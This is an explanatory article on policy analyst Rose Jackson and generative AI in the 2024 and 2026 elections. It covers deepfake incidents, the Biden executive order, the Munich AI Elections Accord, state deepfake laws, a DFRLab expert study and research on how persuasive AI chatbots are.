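# Rose Jackson on generative AI, elections and information integrity

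## Rose Jackson's work and the 2024 elections

Rose Jackson is a former US diplomat who has worked on democracy and human rights for nearly two decades, more recently with a focus on technology. From 2021 she directed the Democracy + Tech Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The initiative was part of the council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies disinformation and online influence operations. She was there in 2024, the first big election year after the general public gained access to generative artificial intelligence (AI), which can write articles, make pictures and copy voices on request.

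Jackson worked on democracy support abroad before moving into technology policy. According to the Atlantic Council's undated profile, *Rose Jackson*, she advised parties and parliaments in East and Southern Africa for the National Democratic Institute, and worked from Benghazi for the International Organization for Migration during the 2011 Libyan uprising. In Washington she advised Senator Chris Coons on foreign policy and national security, then served in the Obama administration as chief of staff of the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor. At the Open Society Foundations, she led a project on reforming US support to foreign militaries and police. She then founded and ran Beacon, a company that used data and marketing technology to get people involved in civic and political life. Before heading the initiative, she was the DFRLab's director of policy, according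 to *Rose Jackson* on the law and security site Just Security.

The council now lists her as a former director. She still held the post on 17 September 2024, when she moderated a conference panel, but the council does not say when she left or what her current position is.

Dean Jackson, who wrote much of the DFRLab's work on AI and elections, is a different person from Rose Jackson, though both have been affiliated with the Atlantic Council. According to his Atlantic Council biography, he is a nonresident fellow of the lab, runs a research consultancy, and was an investigative analyst for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack in 2022. In October 2025 he published an essay on AI and democracy in the *Journal of Democracy*. According to the summary on the journal's *Dean Jackson* page, he argues that the serious dangers are longer term than the recent worry about generative AI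 would suggest. Rose Jackson did not co-write that essay or the article on the 2024 elections that he wrote with Meghan Conroy.

### Generative AI and three election cases

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt, which can be an ordinary sentence. The results can be realistic enough to pass for real recordings, which is why the Brookings paper *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* treats elections as an obvious place for misuse. Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with AI, whether or not they are meant to deceive. A deepfake is a type of synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. An AI-drawn landscape behind a campaign slogan is synthetic media but not a deepfake.

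Two further terms describe how such material may affect public life. Information integrity is the degree to which people can find accurate information and tell where it comes from. The liar's dividend is the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing genuine evidence as an AI fake. A public figure can gain this advantage even if nobody has made a fake, as long as the audience knows fakes are possible.

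The best-known American deepfake of 2024 was an automated phone call imitating President Joe Biden's voice, which voters received on the eve of New Hampshire's presidential primary. Biden's supporters were running a write-in campaign for him, and the recording advised people to stay out of it and "save your vote" for the general election, although voting in a primary doesn't prevent anyone from voting in November. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the episode in *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) as the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter voters in an American election. A political operative later admitted to commissioning the calls. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

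Those two figures cover only the recording, not the cost of placing the calls or the number of people who stayed at home. The method was not new. On the day of Texas's 2020 primary, people received robocalls saying that voting would take place a day later, which didn't require AI. In New Hampshire, AI let the caller use a president's voice and the authority it carried.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls in the United States, responded by ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the existing law on robocalls. As the Brennan Center points out, campaigns may still use cloned voices to call landlines without consent and other phones with the recipient's prior consent. Americans over 65 use landlines more than others do.

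An earlier fake, also audio only, circulated before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. In it, a candidate seemed to discuss election fraud and threaten to raise the price of beer. In *Apocalypse later?*, Dean Jackson and Meghan Conroy (2024) list it with the Biden call and a fake recording of a Chicago mayoral candidate endorsing police violence as high-profile incidents in which generative AI was used to deceive. People often cite the Slovak recording as a warning of how a deepfake can affect a vote. Its timing shows that somebody tried to mislead voters, but showing that it changed the result would require evidence of who heard it, who believed it and who then voted differently.

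The photograph in the third case was real. In August 2024 Donald Trump, the Republican nominee, accused his opponent, Vice President Kamala Harris, of using AI to invent the crowd in a picture of her arrival at a rally. "There was nobody at the plane," he wrote. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own photographs. Supporters of the claim pointed out that the side of Harris's plane showed no reflection of the crowd, but this was because the plane was angled away from it.

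Dean Jackson and Conroy are careful about calling Trump's claim an example of the liar's dividend. The usual worry is that a politician will escape blame by calling proof of his own misconduct a fake, whereas Trump was denying evidence of his opponent's popularity. His claim fits the broad meaning of the term, since he dismissed genuine evidence as AI-made, but whether he gained anything by it is a separate question. Thousands of witnesses and a press corps made the photograph unusually easy to defend. A recording of a private conversation between two people would be much harder to vouch for.

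### Why 2024 drew such concern

In *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, CIVICUS cites a figure from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a science organisation, that 50 countries held competitive national elections in 2024. Dean Jackson and Conroy write that more than half of humanity lived in countries holding an election, though that figure includes children and other residents who could not vote. By either measure, anyone who wanted to try out a new form of deception had an exceptional number of places to do it.

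The tools had also arrived suddenly. Kat Duffy, who directed a DFRLab task force on the future of online spaces, said in a June 2023 talk that the public had had no real exposure to generative AI as of October 2022. A transcript of the talk appears with the Atlantic Council's *Scaling trust on the web* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT, its text-writing program, at the end of November 2022, about fourteen months before the New Hampshire primary. Election officials had prepared for forged documents and doctored photographs before, but those had taken some skill to make, and now a novice could produce a convincing forgery in moments. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) states in its introduction, based on earlier studies, that most people cannot tell AI-made text, audio and images from the real thing.

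Forecasts were correspondingly pessimistic. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, collects examples, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and the remark that anybody who was not worried was not paying attention. In April 2024 the *Washington Post* ran a headline saying that deepfakes threatened to upend elections around the world and that no one could stop them.

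If a fake costs a dollar, a deception campaign can make thousands in many languages, without the clumsy translations that used to give foreign operations away. In April 2024, the Brennan Center listed possibilities such as invented emergencies at polling places, counterfeit election websites and chatbots that give the wrong voting date. Its analysts were cautious about whether AI would persuade people. They did not expect it to overcome partisanship or cut people off from reliable sources they already used, but they argued that even a small effect could matter once it was multiplied by millions.

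Producing more fake messages can deceive more people only if the messages reach them. Making a thousand fake articles does not guarantee a thousand readers, and voters already ignore much of the political mail, texts and calls they receive. The fall in production costs is well documented, but it alone does not show that more people are deceived. Much of the later disagreement about 2024 is over whether cheaper production led to more deception.

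### What Rose Jackson put on record

Jackson's fullest statement on the health of public information came almost a year before ChatGPT's release, when she appeared before a US Senate subcommittee on 9 December 2021 at a hearing on the harms of persuasive technology. In *Written Testimony of Rose Jackson*, Jackson (2021) named three broad harms: the erosion of privacy, the amplification of harmful content by algorithms, and "the compromise of information integrity".

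Jackson described a chain of effects that begins with personalised advertising. Platforms earn their money from it, so they collect as much data about their users as they can and try to keep them on the site. Material that outrages people holds their attention, so the platforms' recommendation systems show more of it. The same data let anyone aim a message, true or false, at the people most likely to respond. As a result, Jackson argued, people have lost part of the shared set of facts on which democracy depends. One of her examples was a hoax in which Russia's Internet Research Agency used coordinated messages to persuade a Louisiana parish that it faced a chemical accident.

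Jackson told the senators that looking at speech alone misses the tools that deliver it. On this account, those tools matter as much as false content, and perhaps more. She asked first for a federal privacy law, and also backed the Honest Ads Act, a bill to extend the disclosure standards for political advertising on television and radio to the internet. As the founder of a company built on data and marketing technology, she was well placed to describe how targeting works. She also warned against overestimating algorithms. In its summary of the hearing, *Democracy + Tech Initiative Director Rose Jackson Testifies to Senate* (2021), DFRLab reports her point that people who think such systems are infallible may defer to them on loans or criminal sentences.

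Jackson did not mention deepfakes in her testimony, but her argument could easily be extended to them, since they spread through the same recommendation systems as other falsehoods.

Her signed commentary on AI itself is brief. She wrote a few paragraphs on President Biden's executive order of October 2023 for *Experts react*, a collection by Brookie, Whitman and colleagues, and a few more on the European Union's AI Act that December for another collection, also titled *Experts react*, by Burwell, Brookie and colleagues. Both pieces are about how governments should regulate AI, and she doesn't mention elections in either. The lab's list of her publications, DFRLab's *Rose Jackson*, also includes an analysis of the languages that platforms' content moderators can read, which she wrote with Konstantinos Komaitis and Jacqueline Malaret.

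Jackson mentioned elections in a speech to a United Nations forum in Geneva on 27 May 2024. In Jackson (2024), *Remarks at the International Telecommunication Union's World Summit on the Information Society*, she said that countless governments, including democratic ones, use censorship, surveillance, content manipulation and the harassment of internet users, "particularly in sensitive moments like elections". The session was about connecting people to the internet, and she offered no view on AI.

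Jackson often chaired panels at public events, a role that mostly involves asking questions. She initiated the task force that Duffy directed, and at its launch in June 2023 she complained that policy debates can feel like arguments over yesterday's challenges while others build the future. According to the Atlantic Council, Bertram Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum moderated that day's panel on generative AI, while Jackson moderated the one on national security. The September 2024 panel, at a conference of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, was about the data that researchers need from platforms to study an election. She opened it by asking her guests what a decade of debate about data access had changed, according to CDT's *Transcript Day 2 2024 Future of Speech Online* (2024).

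Interviewers also mostly asked her about the internet in general. Justin Hendrix spoke to her about democracy and technology for the podcast *The Sunday Show* (2021). Two more interviews followed in August 2023, after the task force had reported. Lawfare's *Can We Build a Trustworthy Future Web?* (2023) covered how companies keep users safe online, and The Community Exchange Podcast's *Can Tech Save Democracy?* (2023) covered technology that might support democracy.

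In her testimony, her two comments on AI law and her Geneva speech, Jackson did not predict what deepfakes would do in 2024 or discuss any of the three cases above. This is partly because the testimony and both comments came before the New Hampshire call, though the Geneva speech came four months after it. Her written positions on AI concern regulation, and the most direct is her response to Biden's order.

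## Her view of US AI policy, and what company promises achieved

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the Atlantic Council published Jackson's response the same day in *What does Biden’s new executive order mean for the future of AI*. Her three-paragraph comment is broadly favourable and doesn't discuss elections.

Jackson first noted that the Commerce Department had released a framework for managing AI risks, the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and officials had more recently negotiated voluntary principles with the major AI companies. Under those principles, which date from July 2023, the companies promised, among other things, to develop ways of marking AI-made sound and pictures. Jackson wrote that these steps had become the basis for US engagement on the guiding principles and code of conduct that the Group of Seven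 (G7), a group of wealthy democracies, had released that morning. She expected similar ideas to come up at the AI Safety Summit in Britain later that week. The G7 code was also voluntary, so although diplomacy spread the companies' promises to more countries, no one was obliged to keep them.

Jackson called the order "more than just posturing" because it required every government agency to examine where AI mattered within its jurisdiction. She saw this as a major step towards a sectoral approach, in which existing agencies each govern AI in their own field instead of one AI law or regulator covering everything. A banking regulator would deal with AI in lending, for example, and a housing agency with AI that screens tenants. She also welcomed the order's "clear call for Congress to pass legislation" and its references to data privacy. She thought the order prepared the United States for the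 hard conversations about AI it still needed to have.

A sectoral approach suits a president who can't get a law through Congress, since agencies can start with the powers they already have. The Federal Communications Commission used existing powers for its robocall ruling, although the ruling didn't depend on Biden's order. But some problems aren't clearly any agency's responsibility. The commission's ruling doesn't cover a deepfake on a social network, for example, which is neither a phone call nor a broadcast.

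Two years earlier, in her Senate testimony, Jackson complained that congressional committees and federal agencies were each examining the same platforms separately. She asked the White House to put one official in charge of coordinating technology policy. She also noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the main regulator of the technology industry, had about 1,100 employees, down from 1,746 in 1979. She didn't repeat either complaint in her comment on the order. Both affect whether a sectoral approach can work, because an instruction to every agency achieves little at agencies that lack the staff to carry it out.

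### Objections to the order

Other contributors to the Atlantic Council collection were less confident that the order would change much. Frances Burwell compared it with the European Union's AI Act, which was then close to agreement. Both called for testing, documentation and openness towards consumers, but the European law carried large fines, while the American order relied on the federal government's influence as a buyer. Lloyd Whitman warned that much of the order's force depended on rules that agencies had yet to write, and that courts could review and a later administration could revoke. Steven Tiell called it the equivalent of "vaporware", the software industry's word for a product that a company announces but never delivers.

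Tiell also disputed Jackson's claim that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was among the order's foundations. Tiell argued that the order had abandoned the Blueprint's approach by leaving out notice, consent, redress and explanation, which had filled two of the Blueprint's five pillars. The two views are compatible if Jackson meant that one policy followed from the other and Tiell was asking what rights citizens would end up with.

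Burwell's contrast with Europe leaves out one part of the order that had legal force. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models report the results of their safety tests. Ramayya Krishnan thought this was an important step beyond voluntary commitments. But the requirement concerned the models' dangers before release, so the government would have learned little from it about who was using an image generator to smear a candidate.

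The most direct objection on elections came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Carter (2023) wrote in *New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Falls Short on Science and Democracy* that the order dealt with AI used to deceive and defraud people but left elections "off the table". He wanted the Federal Election Commission and the Election Assistance Commission to study the risks and develop remedies. Both are independent, so Biden had less power over them than over a government department. Even so, the order came a year before a presidential election, and its main measure against fakes was a plan to issue guidance on labelling.

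Carter doubted that labels would have much effect. People can tamper with a watermark, some companies won't cooperate, and many readers will ignore a label that contradicts what they already believe. Better engineering might help with tampering, and regulation might help with uncooperative companies, but neither would do much about readers who ignore labels.

### The order's revocation and the work on labels

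Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. It had lasted less than fifteen months. Congress had not passed the legislation that Jackson hoped the order would prompt, so no statute preserved its requirements, and Whitman's warning proved correct.

The work on labelling got further than much of the rest. Maia Hamin, another contributor to the Atlantic Council collection, explained that the government had a role because labels are useful only if many AI companies and platforms follow the same standard. She also wanted a way to authenticate genuine recordings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, published its final report on the subject, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, in November 2024. The report is a technical survey and is not binding on companies. It covers watermarks that developers embed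 in the image or sound itself, software that tries to detect fakes, and provenance data, which record how and with what tool someone made a file.

It also came too late for the 2024 presidential race, and labels would not have stopped the fake Biden call, because a phone call has nowhere to display one. Provenance data can also disappear when someone posts a screenshot of a picture instead of the original.

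### Jackson's other comments on law and companies

Jackson commented on the European law in December 2023, in the Atlantic Council's *The EU made a deal on AI rules*. Negotiators had announced a deal but not published the text, and she advised readers to be sceptical of anyone who claimed to know what it would do. She recommended watching two other European laws more closely, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, because they already applied to some uses of AI, such as social media companies' algorithms. She said the United States would first need a comprehensive federal privacy or data protection law "to even have a shot at meaningfully engaging".

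She had asked the Senate for the same law in 2021, and she returned to the subject in February 2024, when Biden restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to countries such as China. Her contribution to the Atlantic Council's *What Biden's new executive order about Americans' sensitive data really does* appeared under a heading about the lack of a federal data protection law. That month she also published a report on TikTok with Seth Stodder and Kenton Thibaut. According to its subtitle, strategic and regulatory confusion was preventing an effective national security response.

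Jackson addressed what companies can do by themselves most clearly in her testimony to senators: "Even with the best of intentions, platforms alone cannot solve these problems." She added that regulation would not be enough either, but that without it everyone else would struggle to play their part. In her Geneva speech of May 2024, she was discussing internet access, not AI companies, when she said that "we cannot simply hope companies will fill these gaps".

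The lab's list of her work from October 2023 to June 2024 includes nothing on election deepfake laws or on technology companies' February 2024 election pledge. The titles the Atlantic Council lists for that February and March are about TikTok and the data order. The pledge is still a good test of the voluntary commitments she named in her comment on Biden's order.

### The AI Elections Accord

Technology companies announced the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, on 16 February 2024. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) puts the number of signatories at 27, among them Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. TikTok and X also signed, so the pledge covered both companies that make AI tools and companies that run the platforms where fakes spread.

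The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive AI election content as convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote. The fake Biden call, which came a few weeks before the signing, would have met this definition.

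The definition doesn't cover text, so it leaves out fake news articles written by AI and chatbots' wrong answers about polling dates. The signatories also excluded models intended for research or mainly for business customers. They acknowledged that forgers can do similar damage with older editing methods, but made no specific commitments about those. Nor does the definition cover Trump's claim about the Harris crowd, because the photograph was real. The companies did promise to support work on certifying authentic content, which might help in such a case.

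The companies made eight commitments, to run through 2024. They agreed to support technology for labelling and tracing content, assess their models for risks, try to detect deceptive material on their platforms, and respond to what they found. They also agreed to share methods with one another, inform the public about their policies, consult outside experts, and support public education.

The accord's wording gave the companies wide discretion. They were "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic content and "seeking to" detect fakes. Their response to a fake had to be appropriate and consistent with free expression, and could be simply to add context. The Munich Security Conference text contains no numerical targets and names no outside body to check the results. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* noted at the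 time that the companies had not committed to banning or removing deepfakes, and suggested that the vagueness had probably helped bring such a varied group together. Rachel Orey, who worked on elections at the Bipartisan Policy Center, said the language wasn't as strong as one might have expected.

There was reason for some of this caution, since a rule that removed every altered image of a politician would also remove parody. The signatories said they would take care to protect satirical, artistic, educational and political expression. But a company could meet every commitment in the accord without taking down a single fake, so it is hard to say what would have counted as breaking the pledge.

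### What the companies reported

The signatories described their own progress in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, which covers February to September 2024 and so leaves out the last weeks of the American campaign. Adobe reported that it had co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the body behind a widely used standard for provenance data. Both are relevant, but Adobe helped found them in 2019 and 2021, well before the accord.

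The same problem affects several of the policies that observers compared with the pledge. According to Just Security's *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of AI in Elections*, OpenAI planned to attach cryptographic provenance data to images generated by DALL-E. Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok said they would label AI-made content, visibly or with hidden watermarks, and Google and Meta would require election advertisers to disclose realistic digital alterations. These measures are more specific than anything in the accord. But Google and Meta announced their advertising rules in the autumn of 2023, and OpenAI announced its plan in January 2024, so these three policies began before the accord, though it may have encouraged companies to keep or extend such policies.

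The reports also do not show whether the measures worked. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many deceptive items a company found, how many it missed, how quickly it acted and how often its detection software was wrong. The companies had committed to "providing transparency to the public", but they could meet that commitment by publishing a policy.

Just Security made much the same criticism in February 2025, as the accord's term was ending. Its reviewers called the commitments an admirable start but found that they generally lacked concrete benchmarks for progress. They considered the accord weaker on transparency than the Santa Clara Principles, under which social media companies should report enforcement figures and the accuracy rates of automated decisions. They also objected to temporary election measures, which can expire before a dispute over the result is settled, and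 wanted companies to keep properly staffed safety teams between elections.

They also recommended more testing. Research by the Center for Democracy and Technology and others had found that leading chatbots gave incorrect information more than a third of the time when asked about elections. A pledge about deliberately deceptive audio, video and images does not protect voters from these wrong answers, which involve no deepfake and need no intent to deceive. Finally, the reviewers proposed better access to data for independent researchers and formal channels for outside experts to advise companies.

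The accord's organisers kept the companies talking. The Munich Security Conference arranged a discussion between signatories and senior decision-makers in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, and helped organise a roundtable with 25 representatives of companies, governments, universities and civil society in February 2025. Such meetings can help companies share warnings, but they are weak evidence that voters were better protected.

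### Platform policies from 2024 to 2026

While companies were making promises about AI, some were cutting the staff who would have to carry out those promises. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness* (2024), published two months before the presidential election, cited reports that Meta and X had reduced their election integrity teams. The institute, which studies extremism and disinformation, also found that platforms sometimes applied lower fact-checking standards to political advertisements than to other posts. Platforms were reluctant to disclose how many people they employed on this work or which languages those people could read.

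Tech Policy Press' *Assessing Platform Preparedness for the 2024 US Election* described how platforms had retreated from some of their 2020 rules. Companies had also worded certain policies more loosely, which gave them more discretion over individual cases. Many platforms told researchers that they had election working groups, but outsiders can't easily tell what these groups do.

By the 2026 midterms, the platforms were supplying generative AI themselves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026), which looked at Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, describes those midterms as the first US election with AI built into every major social media platform, as chatbots, image and video generators, and content moderation. Some of these features arrived only months before the vote. The companies had disclosed little about how they tested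 the features or how far software had replaced human reviewers, and they had cut back professional fact-checking and safety teams in favour of automated systems and notes written by users.

The newer methods can handle far more material than a team of fact-checkers can, and the institute doesn't dismiss them, but it objects that nobody has shown they can serve as the main safeguard during a fast-moving campaign. The accord had treated AI mainly as a source of fakes that platforms would have to catch. Two years later, the same company might supply the image generator, host the picture and use AI to decide whether to remove it.

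Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report on a meeting of researchers and policy experts held days before the midterms, where Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki presented research on how election officials were coping with AI. Their work suggests that election administrators, AI companies and civil society need to coordinate more closely, and that election offices need more money and expertise. The 2024 accord had committed companies to consult civil society groups, academics and other experts, but that commitment didn't mention election officials.

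### Laws on election deepfakes

Federal law covers only some election deepfakes. The Federal Communications Commission's ruling of February 2024 applies to robocalls. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI, saying that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of technology. That ban mainly prohibits fraudulent fundraising and stops candidates and their agents from posing as an opponent's campaign, so it is little use against an anonymous forger with no link to a campaign.

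A Senate committee approved a bill in May 2024 to prohibit deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, but it didn't become law. By the end of 2025, Congress had passed no statute specifically on election deepfakes. It did pass the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request.

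The states have gone further. Texas passed a law in 2019 against deepfake videos made to harm a candidate or influence a vote in the 30 days before an election. By the end of 2025, more than half the states had a law on deepfakes in political messages. Some of these laws ban deceptive fakes close to an election, while others allow them with a disclosure.

In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws passed the previous year to address deceptive election deepfakes. One restricted their distribution, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. The other required large platforms to remove or label them, which he held conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. X was among those who sued over the platform law, although it had signed the Munich accord. These positions are consistent, but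 they show that a company may make a voluntary promise and still oppose a legal duty to do something similar.

States have also had to defend their power to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) linked the moratorium to the Trump administration's efforts to protect industry and limit oversight. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The US still had no federal framework for regulating AI in October 2026, when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported that US law did not require platforms to assess the risks of their AI features or disclose how those features work.

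## What experts consulted by the DFRLab expected from AI in the 2024 election

The Munich accord and the state laws deal mainly with deepfakes. The experts the DFRLab consulted in early 2024 agreed most widely on a slower danger, the loss of public trust. Dean Jackson and Conroy set out the experts' views in *Apocalypse later?*, which the lab published on 17 October 2024, less than three weeks before the presidential election. Rose Jackson worked at the lab at the time, but she did not co-write the study and it doesn't mention her, so its findings are not evidence of what she thought.

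The DFRLab began with nine interviews with people from philanthropy, technology, universities, advocacy groups and political campaigns. It then ran a wider survey, in which respondents rated imagined scenarios by likelihood and potential impact. On 31 January 2024, about ten days after the fake Biden call, many of the respondents discussed the scenarios in focus groups. These were held under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so the quotations are anonymous.

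Suppose respondents score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and researchers multiply the two. A flood of junk news sites might get 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, while a forged recording that decides the presidency gets 2 and 5. Both score 10, which hides the difference between a near-certain nuisance and an unlikely disaster. Multiplying also treats the disaster's impact as only two and a half times the nuisance's, which is surely too little. Keeping the two ratings separate is more informative, and Dean Jackson and Conroy describe their results in terms of both.

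### Likely threats and grave ones

Overall, the experts rated no threat as both highly likely and highly damaging. They rated three as highly likely but only moderately dangerous: the spread of "pink slime", cheap clickbait sites that pass for news and that AI can write in bulk; a deepfake released late in the campaign, when there is little time to expose it; and AI-made evidence of election fraud.

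Political violence fits this scheme less well, because most respondents thought it likely that falsehoods spread with AI would contribute to election violence, and the authors wrote that the impact could be catastrophic. Their assessment also drew on the interviews, the focus groups and earlier research, which may explain the discrepancy. They also pointed out that Americans could start election violence without AI.

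The experts mainly questioned whether anyone would pay attention to clickbait and automated messages. Campaign texts had worked well in 2020, but by 2024 voters had begun to treat them as spam. "Unless AI can pretend to be your brother, the call doesn't matter," one interviewee said. Some participants made an exception for emergencies, when rumours can spread before reporters have checked the facts. In a summer of mass protest like that of 2020, false reports could do serious harm by rousing only a small group, such as an armed militia.

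Respondents disagreed about how much difference AI would make to messages meant to stop people from voting. One thought it would make them "one hundred times more believable", while another thought a hundred paid workers in Russia or China could produce them without it. Both could be right, since the first was talking about how convincing the messages would be and the second about how many there would be.

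One interviewee thought cyberattacks deserved far more attention. The survey included a scenario in which attackers use AI to flood a voter registration website with varied fake applications. Many respondents said such attacks are easy without AI, and that officials already know how to handle them, for example by matching applicants to government records. But nearly all the experts agreed that a successful attack on election systems could damage confidence in the result even if it changed no votes. People who hear that an election board's website is down may conclude that someone has hacked the voting machines, which are separate and often not connected to the internet.

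Declining trust was also the experts' most widely shared concern. A focus-group participant said that large parts of the public may give up on working out what is true if it becomes "too cognitively laborious". They would then disregard reliable reports along with the fakes, and politicians would find it easier to claim the liar's dividend. Dean Jackson and Conroy likened the risk to a cancer rather than a heart attack. Such a slow effect is hard to test. As they acknowledge, faith in American elections was in crisis before ChatGPT existed, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was to blame.

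### Fake audio and local races

Many participants doubted that a fake video of a presidential candidate would do much harm, because national news organisations, which many swing voters still rely on, would debunk it quickly. A fake also doesn't have to be realistic to spread. A crudely edited video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seem drunk went viral without generative AI. People often share such clips because they confirm what they already believe, so extra realism may add little.

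Fake audio is cheaper to make and harder to detect. A forger needs a few minutes of genuine speech and a few pennies, and the listener has no face or background to examine for mistakes. Participants described some detection tools as "less accurate than a coin flip". A platform that relied on such tools might remove a genuine recording and set off a dispute about censorship.

Local candidates have fewer reporters to check false claims about them. The number of working journalists in the United States has been falling since the 1980s, and more newspapers close every year. A false recording of a presidential nominee would attract hundreds of reporters within hours, but one of a county official might go unchecked until after the vote.

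Women running for office also risk being targeted with AI-generated sexual imagery. This happened to Cara Hunter, a member of Northern Ireland's assembly, during her 2022 campaign, and female candidates in Bangladesh faced similar abuse in 2024. Debunking helps less in these cases, because the images can humiliate a candidate even when everyone knows they are fake.

### What the authors recommended

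Eight months after technology companies signed the Munich accord, Dean Jackson and Conroy wrote that self-restraint by the companies and political operatives would not be enough. One of their most urgent recommendations was to educate the public without frightening it. Officials and journalists who tell people that undetectable fakes are everywhere may create the distrust they are trying to prevent. Dean Jackson and Conroy wanted them to teach people to check a claim against trustworthy sources instead of inspecting the image or recording, and suggested working through people voters already know, such as rabbis and little league coaches.

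They proposed a standard for verifying that a message comes from an official source, such as an election board. This is simpler than detecting and labelling all synthetic media, partly because there are far fewer election boards than possible forgers. Labels can also mislead, because users who see some fakes labelled may assume that everything unlabelled is genuine.

The experts preferred laws that target harmful conduct, whatever tool people use for it. They asked Congress for a federal law against voter suppression. They asked regulators to set rules on when political advertisements must disclose AI content and to give researchers better access to data. They also said a data privacy law could reduce the risk from narrowly targeted messages. Rose Jackson wanted such a law too, but that doesn't show that she contributed to the study.

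Some recommendations involved using AI. Government offices could test chatbots that direct voters to official information, as long as staff remained responsible for the results. Survey respondents also thought AI could help check signatures on postal ballots and decide where to put polling stations.

### How far expert opinion can be trusted

Consulting experts is a good way to collect arguments, but it can't measure how many voters saw a fake or changed their vote because of one. Dean Jackson and Conroy do not report how many people answered the survey, so "most respondents" could be a handful of people or dozens. Many of the same people took part in the survey and the focus groups, so the focus groups were not an independent check. The interviewees came from five fields, none of which was election administration, although several scenarios concerned election offices.

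The study was also about the United States. The authors thought the variety of rules and systems across the fifty states gave some protection against a large-scale attack. A country with a single national system would not have that protection. A country with few independent news organisations couldn't count on a fake being debunked quickly, even one of its president.

The forecast has held up reasonably well so far. *Don't Panic Yet* concluded in 2025 that the outsized effects people had predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Dean Jackson returned to the subject with Tim Harper in *Promise and Peril* (2025), where they wrote that people had used generative AI in elections to amplify disinformation, interfere from abroad and automate voter suppression. Threats that materialise without transforming an election roughly fit the description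 "likely but moderate", though the phrase is loose enough to fit many outcomes.

### AI persuasion after GPT-3

The study's view of persuasion has held up less well. Dean Jackson and Conroy thought that many AI tools offered faster production "rather than a giant leap in persuasive power". They relied partly on research in which AI-written headlines performed slightly worse than human ones on average, but equally well after light human editing. That research used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, and the two warned that newer models might produce different results.

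A headline is also a poor guide to how persuasive a chatbot can be, because a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with British adults in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word written message. For the later GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

The strongest evidence against the modest view came in June 2026 from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, which compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated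 to politics.

Randomly recruited members of the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Champion-level debaters shifted it by 8.3 points, after choosing the topics, doing about eight hours of paid research and competing for prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Debaters who returned for coaching could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still shifted opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

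The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write about 55 words at a time instead of 294 and wait about a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters had. This also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, which suggests that the AI's advantage came more from the volume of information than from eloquence. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. For an election, this is more worrying than the debaters' defeat, because a campaign with no regard for the truth would lose little by using such a system.

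AI also did better than professional canvassers at getting people to act. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised average donations by about 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

But most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations. A conversation in January would therefore have little influence on a vote in November, but one in the last week of a campaign might not have time to wear off. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

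In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in which leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

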